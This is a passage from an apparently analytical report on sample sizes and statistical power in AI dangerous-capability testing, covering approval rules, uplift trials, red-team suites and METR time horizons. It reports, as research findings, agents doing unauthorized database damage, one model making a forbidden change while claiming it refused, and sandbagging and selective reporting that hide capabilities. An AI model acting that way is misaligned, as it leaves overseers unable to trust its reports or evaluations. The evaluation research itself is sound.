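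Liability changes the developer's choice of sample size only if it is large. As long as L is smaller than B, the developer profits on balance even from a miss, so the smallest test is still its best choice under the show-crossing rule. If L is instead five times B, and the developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its model is at 60% rather than 40%, it would choose about 200 items under the same rule, because it wants to find out which is true.

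But L is an expected loss, so if only one miss in a hundred led to harm that someone traced back to the model, the damage would have to be more than 100 times B before the developer preferred the larger test. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so its calculation understates the harm the worst catastrophes would do to the public. Economists call a company judgment-proof when the damages it owes exceed its worth.

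### Approval rules as a screen

The economic literature mostly concerns an applicant that has to prove its case, as under the rule-out rule. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, asked why regulators insist on strict statistical tests when they could pick whichever option the evidence favors. That alternative is the best-estimate rule, and it amounts to a test at the 50% level.

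Tetenov models approval as a game between a regulator and the proponent of an innovation, such as a new drug. Only the proponent knows whether the innovation works. The regulator announces in advance which results it will accept, and the proponent then decides whether to spend c on a trial. The proponent gains b from approval even if the innovation is bad, so a risk-neutral proponent pays for the trial only if the probability of approval is at least c/b. Tetenov proved that any test that approves bad innovations with a probability below c/b is minimax, meaning that it gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator's worst-case payoff is then zero, because proponents of bad innovations don't run trials. Phase III is the large final trial before a drug's approval, and in *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016) he put the resulting test level for an average Phase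 III trial at about 15%, which is more lenient than the usual 5%.

The same condition applies to the gamble on five items. The test costs 0.5% of the gain and offers a 1% chance of obtaining it, so the developer takes the test. If a developer can reduce the cost of a test by making it smaller, the test becomes a weaker screen. Under a show-crossing rule, the test doesn't screen developers at all, because they obtain clearance without having to prove anything.

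Tetenov also cites an earlier result that doesn't involve strategic behavior. Suppose a regulator wants to limit its losses, and its loss from an error grows with the distance between the truth and the threshold. A 5% test is then justified only if errors in one direction count 102 times as heavily as errors in the other. If a false alarm counted three times as much as a miss, the right test would have a level of about 34%. For capability thresholds, using a show-crossing rule at the 5% level therefore means treating a false alarm as about a hundred times worse than a miss of the same size, which is hard to defend for a catastrophic capability. The opposite weighting, which supports a 5% rule-out rule, is at least arguable, though a developer might reply that unnecessary safeguards burden ordinary users every day.

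*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same conflict. In its example, a trial costs $10 million and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, the company expects $5 million from testing an ineffective drug, which is less than the trial costs, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval brings $1 billion, it expects $50 million and runs the trial. Whether the 5% standard deters a company from testing an ineffective drug therefore depends on how much the company would profit from approval.

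They solve this by letting the profit depend on the strength of the evidence. The regulator offers a menu of contracts, none of which pays the maker of an ineffective drug more on average than the cost of the trial. They show that such payoffs correspond to e-values, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when there is no real effect, and that offering the full menu is the regulator's best policy against the worst case. An AI regulator could similarly let a small test that finds no dangerous capability justify a release to a few vetted customers, and require a large one for a general release. The developer could still choose its sample size, but a small one would earn it less.

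These models leave out much of what matters in capability testing. In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), for instance, the agent decides only whether to submit a proposal. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) lists as one extension a sequential model in which the regulator pays part of the cost of the experiments. This subsidy would help the developer of the 40% model under a rule-out rule. It would do little in the show-crossing case, because a developer that fears what more test items may reveal would not want them even for free.

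### An applicant that decides when to stop

In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) let the applicant choose how much evidence to collect. The applicant pays for research step by step, and everyone sees the results. After each step it can continue, apply for approval or give up. It profits from approval whether or not the product is good, while the evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one.

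If the applicant can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops gathering evidence as soon as the evidence is just strong enough for approval, which leaves the evaluator indifferent between approving and rejecting. The applicant doesn't value the information for its own sake, so it collects no more than it needs. It also gives up if the evidence looks bad enough. If the evaluator favors approval from the start, the applicant has no reason to do any research. A show-crossing rule puts the developer in much the same position.

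If the evaluator can refuse and ask for more research, it demands stronger evidence, since it doesn't pay for the research. But the higher standard leads the applicant to abandon doubtful products sooner. Henry and Ottaviani proved that both sides do better if the evaluator commits beforehand to a fixed, somewhat lower standard.

How much authority the evaluator should have depends on what research costs and how much harm delay does. If research is free and delay is harmless, an applicant who decides how much evidence to collect gets too many harmful products approved, while an evaluator committed to a standard approves no harmful products and rejects no good ones. If research is costly or delay does damage, the ranking largely reverses, and leaving the decision to the applicant can be better for society as a whole. Developers could cite this result against a strict rule-out rule. But the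 result comes from comparing total benefits, with the applicant's profit counted in full and the harm from a bad approval treated as a fixed sum. The larger that sum, the weaker the argument for letting the developer decide how much evidence to collect.

### Choosing which results to show

A developer can also run many tests and report only some of them. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees n random observations with one who sees the n highest from a larger set of k, picked by an interested party who sees all k. The selected sample is sometimes more informative. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, but it varies about 40% less than a single draw. An evaluator who knows that it is the best of ten can subtract the shift and get a more precise measurement. With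 exponential noise, where extreme values are more common, the highest of ten varies more than a single draw, so selection makes the sample less informative.

The paper then lets the interested party choose k in secret. If extra draws cost little and the noise is normally distributed, an evaluator who asks for a single observation does better than one who pays for a random sample of any size, or one who leaves the whole design, including the sample size, to the other side. Di Tillio and colleagues thus give a theoretical reason for an evaluator to fix the number of results it will look at.

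A developer that wants its model to look weak would report the lowest results, and with normal noise the mathematics is the mirror image of reporting the highest. The economic model's assumption that the evaluator correctly anticipates how many draws the other side has taken is harder to apply, because the reader of a safety report often has no idea how many versions of a test the developer tried. For example, if a developer ran ten independent 20-item tests on a model with a true rate of 60% and published only the worst, the published score would average around 43%, and a reader who took it for a random result would place the model below the threshold.

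### Competition and thin testing budgets

The models above concern one test of one product. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modeled a series of increasingly capable AI systems. They placed dangers on a single scale and gave the tests at each level a sensitivity r, the rate at which those tests detect an ability of that level. The developer's estimate of danger is the highest level that any test has revealed. If r is constant and the true danger exceeds the threshold by d, the chance that no test has yet revealed the crossing is exp(−r × d).

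They illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. With sensitive tests, the developer notices the crossing after half a step of progress on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive, it takes 1.5 steps on average, and just under 10% of crossings are still undetected at the top of the scale. If testing thins out above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to about 10% with the sensitive tests and 40% with the less sensitive ones. If the threshold is above the level where testing thins out, the chance exceeds 80% with either kind of test.

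In a second set of simulations, developers compete and gain from releasing first, so they spend less on new tests as competition intensifies. Early investment keeps the estimates accurate for a while. Then the systems' capabilities exceed what the tests can measure, and the chance of detecting that a system has crossed a threshold falls sharply, soon after a period in which everything seemed under control.

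Bova and colleagues stress that their numbers are only illustrative. Their model has no false alarms. They also assume, citing earlier models of technology races, that competition reduces testing budgets, so the simulations show the effects of such a reduction but are not evidence that it happens. Sample size enters the model only indirectly, since a test with few items has low power and therefore low sensitivity. Bova and colleagues advise splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers, and starting early, because a late start requires spending more in less time for even a moderate chance of detection.

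### Other reasons for small samples

An incentive to run small tests does not show that any developer keeps its tests small on purpose. In the economic model, under the show-crossing rule, the developer of a harmless AI model prefers the same tiny test as the developer of a dangerous one, so nobody can infer what a developer believes from the size of its test alone.

Samples are also small for practical reasons. Few specialists can write and check test questions, and a developer may not want many people to see detailed questions about making a pathogen. An uplift trial needs participants, supervision and often weeks of work. Bova and colleagues point out that a developer who can guess a rival's release date has a soft deadline for its own tests, and that outside evaluators face time pressure too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had far fewer resources for its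 pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 than its own example protocol specified.

Schedules are not an entirely innocent explanation, however, because the developer sets them. If a company always finds time to train a larger model but never to write more test items, that choice reflects its priorities, even if nobody there ever thought about statistical power.

A developer also has reasons to choose a larger sample. If it misses a dangerous capability, it risks lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers, and its own staff may object long before that. Henry and Ottaviani note that their analysis can include an applicant who suffers from liability or a damaged reputation when a bad product gets through, although this complicates it. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) finds that liability helps discourage excessive experimentation when an activity has small benefits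 for others, but can stifle activities with large benefits.

Reputation gives developers an incentive to test well only if outsiders can tell a good test from a poor one. If they can, the developer of a harmless model has a reason to run 200 items and publish the results, and outsiders become suspicious of developers that publish nothing. Economists call this unraveling. A show-crossing rule works against it by giving the same favorable verdict to a developer that ran 10 items and one that ran 200. Bova and colleagues also warn that companies competing to look safe may favor tests of risks that shrink as models improve, and that managers under deadline pressure may explain away an early warning as a false positive.

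### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions, so in principle one could test them. If scarcity is the main cause, sample sizes should follow the price of items, regardless of whether an unclear result helps the developer. A developer should then run small tests of weapons knowledge and large tests of programming, where items are cheap. If incentives matter, tests should also be smaller wherever an unclear result helps the developer. In product comparisons, the same company has to show that its model is better, so it benefits from precision. If it ran large, well-powered comparisons for marketing but tiny tests of equally cheap items for a safety report, the difference would be hard to attribute to cost.

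A developer's response to a close result is also evidence of whether it wants to know the truth. If it does, it adds test items as its models approach the threshold, because reaching a verdict there takes far more data. A developer that benefits from uncertainty keeps the test as it was or replaces it with a judgment. Records of when testing stopped would also help, especially if they showed that the developer repeated tests with unfavorable results but not those with favorable ones.

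A change in a framework's rules can serve as a natural experiment. If a framework once required the developer to show that a model was safe and now requires evidence that it is dangerous, as a comparison of Anthropic's earlier and present wording suggests, the incentive account predicts smaller tests after the change for items of similar cost. The models, the budget and other factors also change over the same period, so one such case would prove little.

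Outside testers could provide a cleaner comparison, as long as they have enough time with the model. A government institute, for example, faces the same shortage of specialists but gains nothing when a model is cleared. If its samples are just as small as the developer's, the shortage is the more likely explanation for the small samples. The most direct evidence would come from a third party offering to pay for more test items and supply the experts. A developer limited by cost would accept unless secrecy or the release date prevented it, and it could say which.

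## Audits of automated tests with few items or few runs

A developer can run an automated test without recruiting participants or booking a laboratory, so expense is a weaker excuse for a small sample than in an uplift trial. Outsiders can also audit automated tests more easily, because many question sets are public and anyone can count the items.

### What a clean run can prove

Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs audited eight widely used test suites in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The earlier figure of about 3,700 prompts per model comes from this paper. Most of the suites consist of prompts that ask for something harmful, and testers count how often the model complies. Kaur simulated comparisons between a model that gives a harmful response to 1% of prompts and one that does so for 0.5%, because halving the rate is the improvement developers most commonly claim.

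No suite reached the customary 80% power. The table shows four of the suites, and its last two columns give the chance that a model with the stated harm rate completes the suite without a harmful response.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate | Clean run at a 1% rate | Clean run at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 78% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 1.8% | 67% |
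| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.5% | 59% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | under 0.1% | 12% |

Seven of the eight suites have the roughly 300 prompts that a clean run needs to exclude a 1% harm rate, despite the very low values in the power column. Half of the suites also have adequate power to compare two models when one has a harm rate of 8% and the other has half that rate. For rare harms a clean run is weak evidence, as the last column shows.

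Kaur also calculated how far a clean run should shift someone's belief about a model's harm rate. Suppose the rate is either 1% or 0.5%. The chance of no harmful responses to 520 prompts is about 0.5% at the higher rate and about 7.4% at the lower, so a clean run should divide the odds on the higher rate by about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances of a clean run are 59% and 77%, and the odds fall by less than a quarter. If they are one in 100,000 and half that, a clean run barely changes the odds, whereas a single harmful response doubles them.

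How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the two rates being compared seem equally likely beforehand, the tester needs 915 clean prompts to decide at a rate of 1%, about 9,200 at 0.1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the feasible limit. For harms rarer than about 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean responses would not halve the odds, so Kaur advises developers to look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger suites.

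Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence about a model's safety than a fixed list of prompts. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. Achieving the same reduction with a fixed list would take about 4,400 prompts when the harm rate is 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, even five failures in a row reduce the odds by less than that. A campaign counts as only one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred messages, because each message responds to the last.

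Apart from XSTest and SafetyBench, these suites measure harmful responses, not capability. A model may refuse to explain something it knows, or answer every prompt without knowing anything dangerous. XSTest uses 250 harmless prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur also assumed the harm rates rather than measuring them. The power figures therefore don't directly measure the power of capability tests.

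The arithmetic of independent trials does carry over, and so does Kaur's question about elicitation. A failure is informative only if the procedure would have brought out the ability had the model had it, which testers can check by trying the procedure on a model known to have the ability. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report the procedure's success rate on them. For a dangerous ability that no earlier model has had, there may be no reference model.

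Kaur's example of an unclear trial unit also applies here. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave four harmful cases among 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the company sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published figures.

### Concluding that a capability is absent

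A model usually solves some items in a capability test, so the tester needs a method that works for any number of successes. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a workshop paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives an exact test for concluding that a model's success rate is below a stated threshold. This corresponds to the rule-out rule. With a threshold of 1%, the tester may claim the capability is absent if a model whose true success rate is exactly 1% would do as badly as the tested model at most 5% of the time. That takes 299 attempts with no successes, 473 with one or 628 with two.

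They also propose a sequential test, in which the tester checks the evidence after every item and stops when it is strong enough. Suppose a developer hopes to show that its model solves 40% of items, below the 50% threshold in the worked example. The tester tracks the probability of the results at a 40% rate divided by their probability at a 50% rate. This ratio starts at 1. Each solved item multiplies it by 0.8 (0.4/0.5), and each failed item multiplies it by 1.2 (0.6/0.5). If the ratio reaches 16, the tester declares the capability absent. If it falls to 0.21, the tester stops without clearing the model. These limits come from the 5% error rate and 80% power (0.80/0.05 and 0.20/0.95).

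A model at 40% needs just under 100 items on average, compared with about 160 in a test of fixed size. This is consistent with the saving of up to 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report for capabilities that are truly absent. A model at 20% needs only about 28. Developers who use a test that adjusts its own length therefore don't have to guess in advance how far the model is from the threshold, although any single test can still need more items than the fixed one.

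The developer must set the stopping rule before running the first item. A developer that checks the score after each item, and stops as soon as an ordinary fixed-size test would clear the model, will clear borderline models far more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. The items must also be roughly independent and come in random order. If they come from a few templates, the likelihood ratio moves faster than the evidence justifies.

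Bukkapatnam and Karuturi add corrections for testing several capabilities at once, including the Bonferroni correction. Here that correction makes it harder to declare a danger absent, whereas it makes a danger harder to find under a rule that requires showing that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that wants to clear ten capabilities against a 1% threshold would need 528 clean attempts for each instead of 299.

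They applied their tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations that reported negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Their abstract names none of the evaluations and gives no sample sizes, so it is not evidence against any particular developer.

### One run per task

Even a test with enough items can mislead if the model attempts each one only once. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, examined this problem with AI agents that could change records in simulated customer-service and IT databases. Each of the 20 tasks gave an agent a chance to do unauthorized damage, for instance by deleting records outside its assignment or pushing through a change that still needed a board's approval. A program, not an AI grader, compared the database before and after each run. The study tested nine models, mostly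 with 8 or 16 runs per task, for a total of 2,128 runs.

No model did damage on every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 of 16 runs. The main analysis covered the 13 combinations of model and task in which damage occurred. In these, the chance that a single run showed no damage averaged 80%. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor who did four runs would see no damage about half the time, and would need 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing none below 5%.

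The 80% figure has weaknesses, most of which Khurdi points out. It comes from the models used to calibrate the tasks. On three models held out for confirmation, the figure was 57.5%, but it rested on five combinations, fewer than the minimum of eight that Khurdi had set in advance, so the paper reports it as underpowered. Weighting those combinations by the number of damaging runs lowers it to 49.4%. Khurdi also designed the tasks to cause damage some of the time, so the study does not show how common erratic damage is in ordinary work. Another bias pushes the figure down, because a model that does damage once in 20 runs on average gets through eight runs without damage about two times in three, and the count leaves out such cases.

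Damage of this kind is not a capability threshold, but the study helps to show how much information repeated runs add. Khurdi found a correlation of 0.212 between runs of the same task, across the confirmation models and the two most advanced ones, far below the 0.744 in Zhou and colleagues' programming tests. At the lower figure, 20 tasks with ten runs each are equivalent to about 69 independent attempts rather than 26. Extra runs therefore add much more information about behavior that varies between runs than about problems a model either can or cannot solve. A developer has to measure the correlation to know which case applies.

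### Too few hard tasks

As models improve, a test can also run out of items at the difficulty that matters. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the best-documented case. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR has professionals attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve of success against task length and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50% as the time horizon.

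The tasks near that crossing point provide most of the information about a model's horizon, because a model that solves every short task could have almost any longer horizon. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit is more than four times the estimate. METR described its error bars as historically about a factor of two in each direction, and worse for recent models as the task suite began to saturate. If a developer had set a threshold at eight hours, the show-crossing and best-estimate rules would have put the model below it, and the rule-out rule would have put it above.

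A week later METR (2026) released a suite with 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The intervals for recent models became significantly tighter, especially at the upper end. Adding long tasks narrows the interval for a model's success rate on them. If a model solves 7 out of 14, the exact 95% interval is 23% to 77%, compared with about 33% to 70% if it solves 16 out of 31.

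The larger suite was adequate for only a few months. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Scoring such tasks requires human judgment, which adds another source of error.

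METR gains nothing from a favorable verdict, and it also ran short of hard items. This is consistent with samples being small because hard items are scarce, at least for long tasks, where each human attempt takes a professional a day or more. Scarcity does not justify small tests made of items that are easy to produce.

METR's repeated runs only partly make up for the shortage of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR says it doesn't report horizons at 99% reliability because they would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human times are hard to get. If a threat scenario depends on an AI system that almost never fails, testing for it therefore requires a different and larger set of items than measuring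 a 50% horizon does.

### When elicitation or the proxy is the larger error

METR's January note also says that time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, far more than the factor of two to four in its error bars. A critic could fairly argue that sampling error is secondary. Adding more items of the same kind will not help if the testers failed to bring out the model's ability or chose tasks that only loosely resemble the real harm.

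The critic is partly right. Suppose the 60% model from the worked example, which has crossed a 50% threshold, solves only 45% of the items because the testers gave it poor tools. Under the rule-out rule, a test wrongly clears it 6% of the time with 20 items, 36% with 200, and 93% with 1,000. The error becomes more likely because more items give a more precise estimate of the 45% rate, which is itself too low. Near a 50% score, the standard error is about 0.5/√n, so it equals a 15-point elicitation gap at 11 items and a 5-point gap at 100. Beyond those sizes, better elicitation usually improves the measurement more than further items do.

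*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart, states the objection generally. Completing a task shows that a model has at least that ability, but failing tasks, however many, does not show that it has no greater ability. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of other questions from the same set, but it may do significantly better on real tasks, which do not come from that set. Kaur's upper bounds on harm rates do not contradict this, because they hold only for one kind of prompt and one way of eliciting responses. Kaur also compared two of the suites with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the suites resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries, but the queries came from ordinary users and so do not indicate what attackers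 would type.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a multiple-choice test on pathogen synthesis as an example of a loose proxy for an amateur's attempt to build a biological weapon. It also notes that nobody can run evaluations constantly, so a model's abilities may change between tests, for instance when someone gives it better tools.

The usual remedy for weak elicitation is a safety margin. *Safety Cases* (2024) accepts an inability argument as conservative only if the developer shows a large margin, because changes after release could make a system more capable. Even for GPT-2, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, the paper describes later enhancements as hard to rule out entirely.

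However, a test needs more items if the developer adds a margin for abilities its testers may have failed to bring out. Suppose a model solves 20% of the items and the threshold is 50%. Without a margin, about 18 items give an 80% chance of showing that the model is below the threshold. With a margin of 20 percentage points, the developer has to show that the measured rate is below 30%, which takes about 120 items for the same chance.

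Elicitation also needs data. METR tries out tools and instructions on a small development set before it runs the main test, and afterwards checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. With a small development set, testers can easily choose the worse method. If one method truly achieves 60% and another 50%, and a tester tries each on 20 separate items, the worse method scores higher about one time in five. The inability template from the UK's AI Security Institute calls for evidence that the testers followed best practice against sandbagging and ordinary under-elicitation. When the choice between methods is close, this evidence should include the number of items used to make it.

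Under a show-crossing rule, weak elicitation and small samples both make a crossing harder to demonstrate, because weak elicitation lowers the model's score and a small sample raises the score needed. Even with 20 items, the poorly equipped model in the example above would reach the critical score of 15 less than 1% of the time, compared with 13% if the testers had brought out its full ability.

Some measurement errors would occur even with many items and runs. In 12 of 16 runs on one of Khurdi's tasks, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change and said it had refused. A grader who read only the model's final messages would have scored all 12 as safe, and more runs would have added more wrong scores.

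Proxies can also overstate danger. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that the models it tests do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google on their internal AI use to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap is growing. The companies chose what to measure and publish, so the data are not an independent check, but they are closer to the work in question than a fixed set of test tasks. Under a rule-out rule, an overly easy proxy causes false alarms, and a larger sample would make them more frequent.

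### How hard the test should be

A test's difficulty determines which results are informative. If the items are much easier than causing the real harm, a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but a pass leaves the tester unsure. If the items are very hard, a pass is alarming but a failure reveals little. Righetti's post *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues for tests that come closer to what an attacker would have to do. A beginner using a pipette may mismeasure tiny volumes or contaminate the tip, and learning such skills often takes months with experienced scientists. A written test doesn't measure these skills, so a model can pass it without being able to guide a beginner through the work.

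One reader replied that this was a weak defense because they had learned to pipette as a high-school intern, and added that people with radical beliefs and science degrees are not hard to find. Another suggested several levels of tests for several levels of danger. The disagreement is partly about which attacker matters, and a larger sample cannot resolve that.

Testing at several levels of difficulty requires more items in total. A developer with 160 items at one level has 80% power against a model ten points from the threshold. If it splits them evenly among four levels, the 40 items at each give the same power only against a model 20 points away. Moving all the items to the hardest level would avoid the split but lose the early warning that easier tests give. Sequential testing partly solves the problem, because the tester can stop early at levels where the model clearly succeeds or fails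 and use the remaining items where the result is close. Righetti also argues for a large randomized trial in which people do the laboratory work themselves.

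## Randomized trials with human participants

Righetti is a senior author of the largest public trial of that kind, the one CSIS mentions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience five practical tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Four of the 77 people who could use leading AI models completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. Much of the difficulty in interpreting the trial comes from how few people in either group completed the sequence.

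### How an uplift trial works

Most capability thresholds for weapons concern what people could do with a model's help, so an uplift trial matches their wording more closely than an automated test does. The organizers recruit people who resemble the attacker in the threat scenario, such as novices or trained biologists. They randomly assign each person to a group that may use AI or a control group that has only the internet, and give both groups the same tasks and the same amount of time. Graders then score the work without knowing which group it came from. The measured uplift is the difference between the groups' results.

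Random assignment is necessary because people differ so much. If volunteers could choose their group, the more confident ones might pick the AI and do better even if it didn't help them. Randomized groups can still differ, but only by chance, so the ordinary formulas for sampling error apply.

Trials report uplift on several scales. If 5% of participants succeed without AI and 10% with it, the difference is five percentage points and the risk ratio is 2. The odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in the two groups, is 2.1. The two ratios are close when success is rare, but a rise from 50% to 75% gives a risk ratio of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 3.

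These trials are expensive because each person supplies only one result on the main outcome. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, each result took up to 156 hours (39 four-hour sessions), and the whole trial took up to about 24,000 hours of participants' time. Planning trials, in which people only write down how they would proceed, are shorter but have other expenses. For OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 100 people passed criminal background checks, signed confidentiality agreements and received training, and staff monitored the experts in person at a secure site. OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, according to Walsh (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024). At that rate, 50 experts working five hours each cost $25,000, so their pay for the test itself was probably not the main expense. Walsh also lists the expense of staff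 to recruit participants and run the experiment, and of biosecurity experts to grade the answers.

OpenAI also said it kept its trial small because every repetition exposes a new group of people to information about biological threats, and it wanted to expose as few people as it could without compromising the evaluation. This is a serious argument against large planning trials about real threats. It applies less to a trial like that of Hong and colleagues, who used harmless materials and tasks that were not dangerous even in combination.

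Long trials also tend to lag behind the technology. Two new models came out during the eight weeks, and the results appeared six months after the last session. A trial with many more participants would probably take even longer, and the models it tested would be more out of date when its results appeared.

### Two groups and a rare success

An uplift trial needs far more data than a comparison with a fixed threshold because both of its groups are samples. The worked example took about 160 items to tell a 60% success rate from a 50% threshold. With the same one-sided test and 80% power, telling a 60% success rate in one group from a 50% rate in the control group takes about 305 people per group, or 610 in all.

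The usual approximation for the number of people per group is

n ≈ [z_α × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, p̄ is their average, z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test or 1.645 for a one-sided one, and z_β is 0.842 for 80% power. The table applies it to an AI system that doubles the success rate.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group, two-sided test | People per group, one-sided test |
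|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 23 | 18 |
| 20% | 40% | 82 | 64 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 | 157 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 | 343 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,320 | about 1,830 |

The AI is equally helpful in every row, but the required sample grows a hundredfold. When the baseline halves, the gap between the groups also halves, but the noise falls only by a factor of about 1.4, so the trial needs roughly twice as many people. This is a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, because novices nearly always fail realistic tasks. A trial as long as Hong and colleagues' with 435 people in each group would take up to about 136,000 hours of participants' time.

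Measuring performance more finely than pass or fail can reduce the number of participants a trial needs. Suppose people's underlying skill follows a bell-shaped curve, and the AI shifts the whole curve slightly. Recording only whether each person passed discards about a third of the information in the scores if the pass mark is in the middle of the curve, and more than three quarters if only 5% of people reach it. In the second case, a pass-or-fail trial would need over four times as many people as one that recorded full scores. However, partial progress on a task is further from the harm than completing it, and someone has to judge how much a given amount of progress matters.

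A trial also loses power if participants with AI access don't use it. If a fifth of them ignore the model and the rest gain as expected, the average gain falls by 20% and the required sample rises by about 56%. In OpenAI's trial, a small fraction of the people with access never used the model, while others relied on it exclusively. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Real attackers may also use the model badly, but a determined one would have longer to learn than a volunteer.

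### The laboratory trial with 153 participants

Hong and colleagues did a power analysis in advance. They expected success rates on the three core tasks of 53%, 58.5% and 42% without AI, and 58%, 85.5% and 63% with it. A participant had to complete all three tasks to count as a success, so they multiplied the rates and allowed for some correlation between tasks. This gave expected success rates of 18.8% for the internet group and 40.4% for the AI group. Detecting that difference with 90% power in a one-sided test takes about 75 people per group, and they recruited 76 and 77.

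The plan was sound for the effect it assumed. Specialists and experienced forecasters had separately predicted rates of 12% and 27%, and even at those rates the trial would have had about 76% power. But the tasks proved much harder than the pilot work had suggested, and the chance of completing all of several tasks falls quickly as each one gets harder. For example, a novice with a 40% chance at each of three independent tasks completes all three only 6.4% of the time.

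The actual success rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62; one-sided P = 0.759). Given five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13, or 17%, for a significant result. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17% from a baseline of 6.6%. A trial of this size would therefore miss a near-doubling of the success rate about two times in three.

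Under a show-crossing rule, the models count as below the threshold because the trial did not show that they cross it. The best-estimate rule gives the same verdict because the AI group did slightly worse. Under a rule-out rule, the verdict depends on how much uplift the threshold allows, since the interval excludes a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling. If AI made no difference and 5% of novices succeeded either way, a trial would need roughly 240 people per group to have 80% power to exclude a rise to 10%.

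Because the main outcome was so uninformative, Hong and colleagues also fitted a model that pooled all five tasks. It assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, so the estimate for each task also uses data from the others, and it allows for differences in skill between participants. The model estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. For the sequence of three core tasks, the model estimated a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79, because the other data pulled the estimate up.

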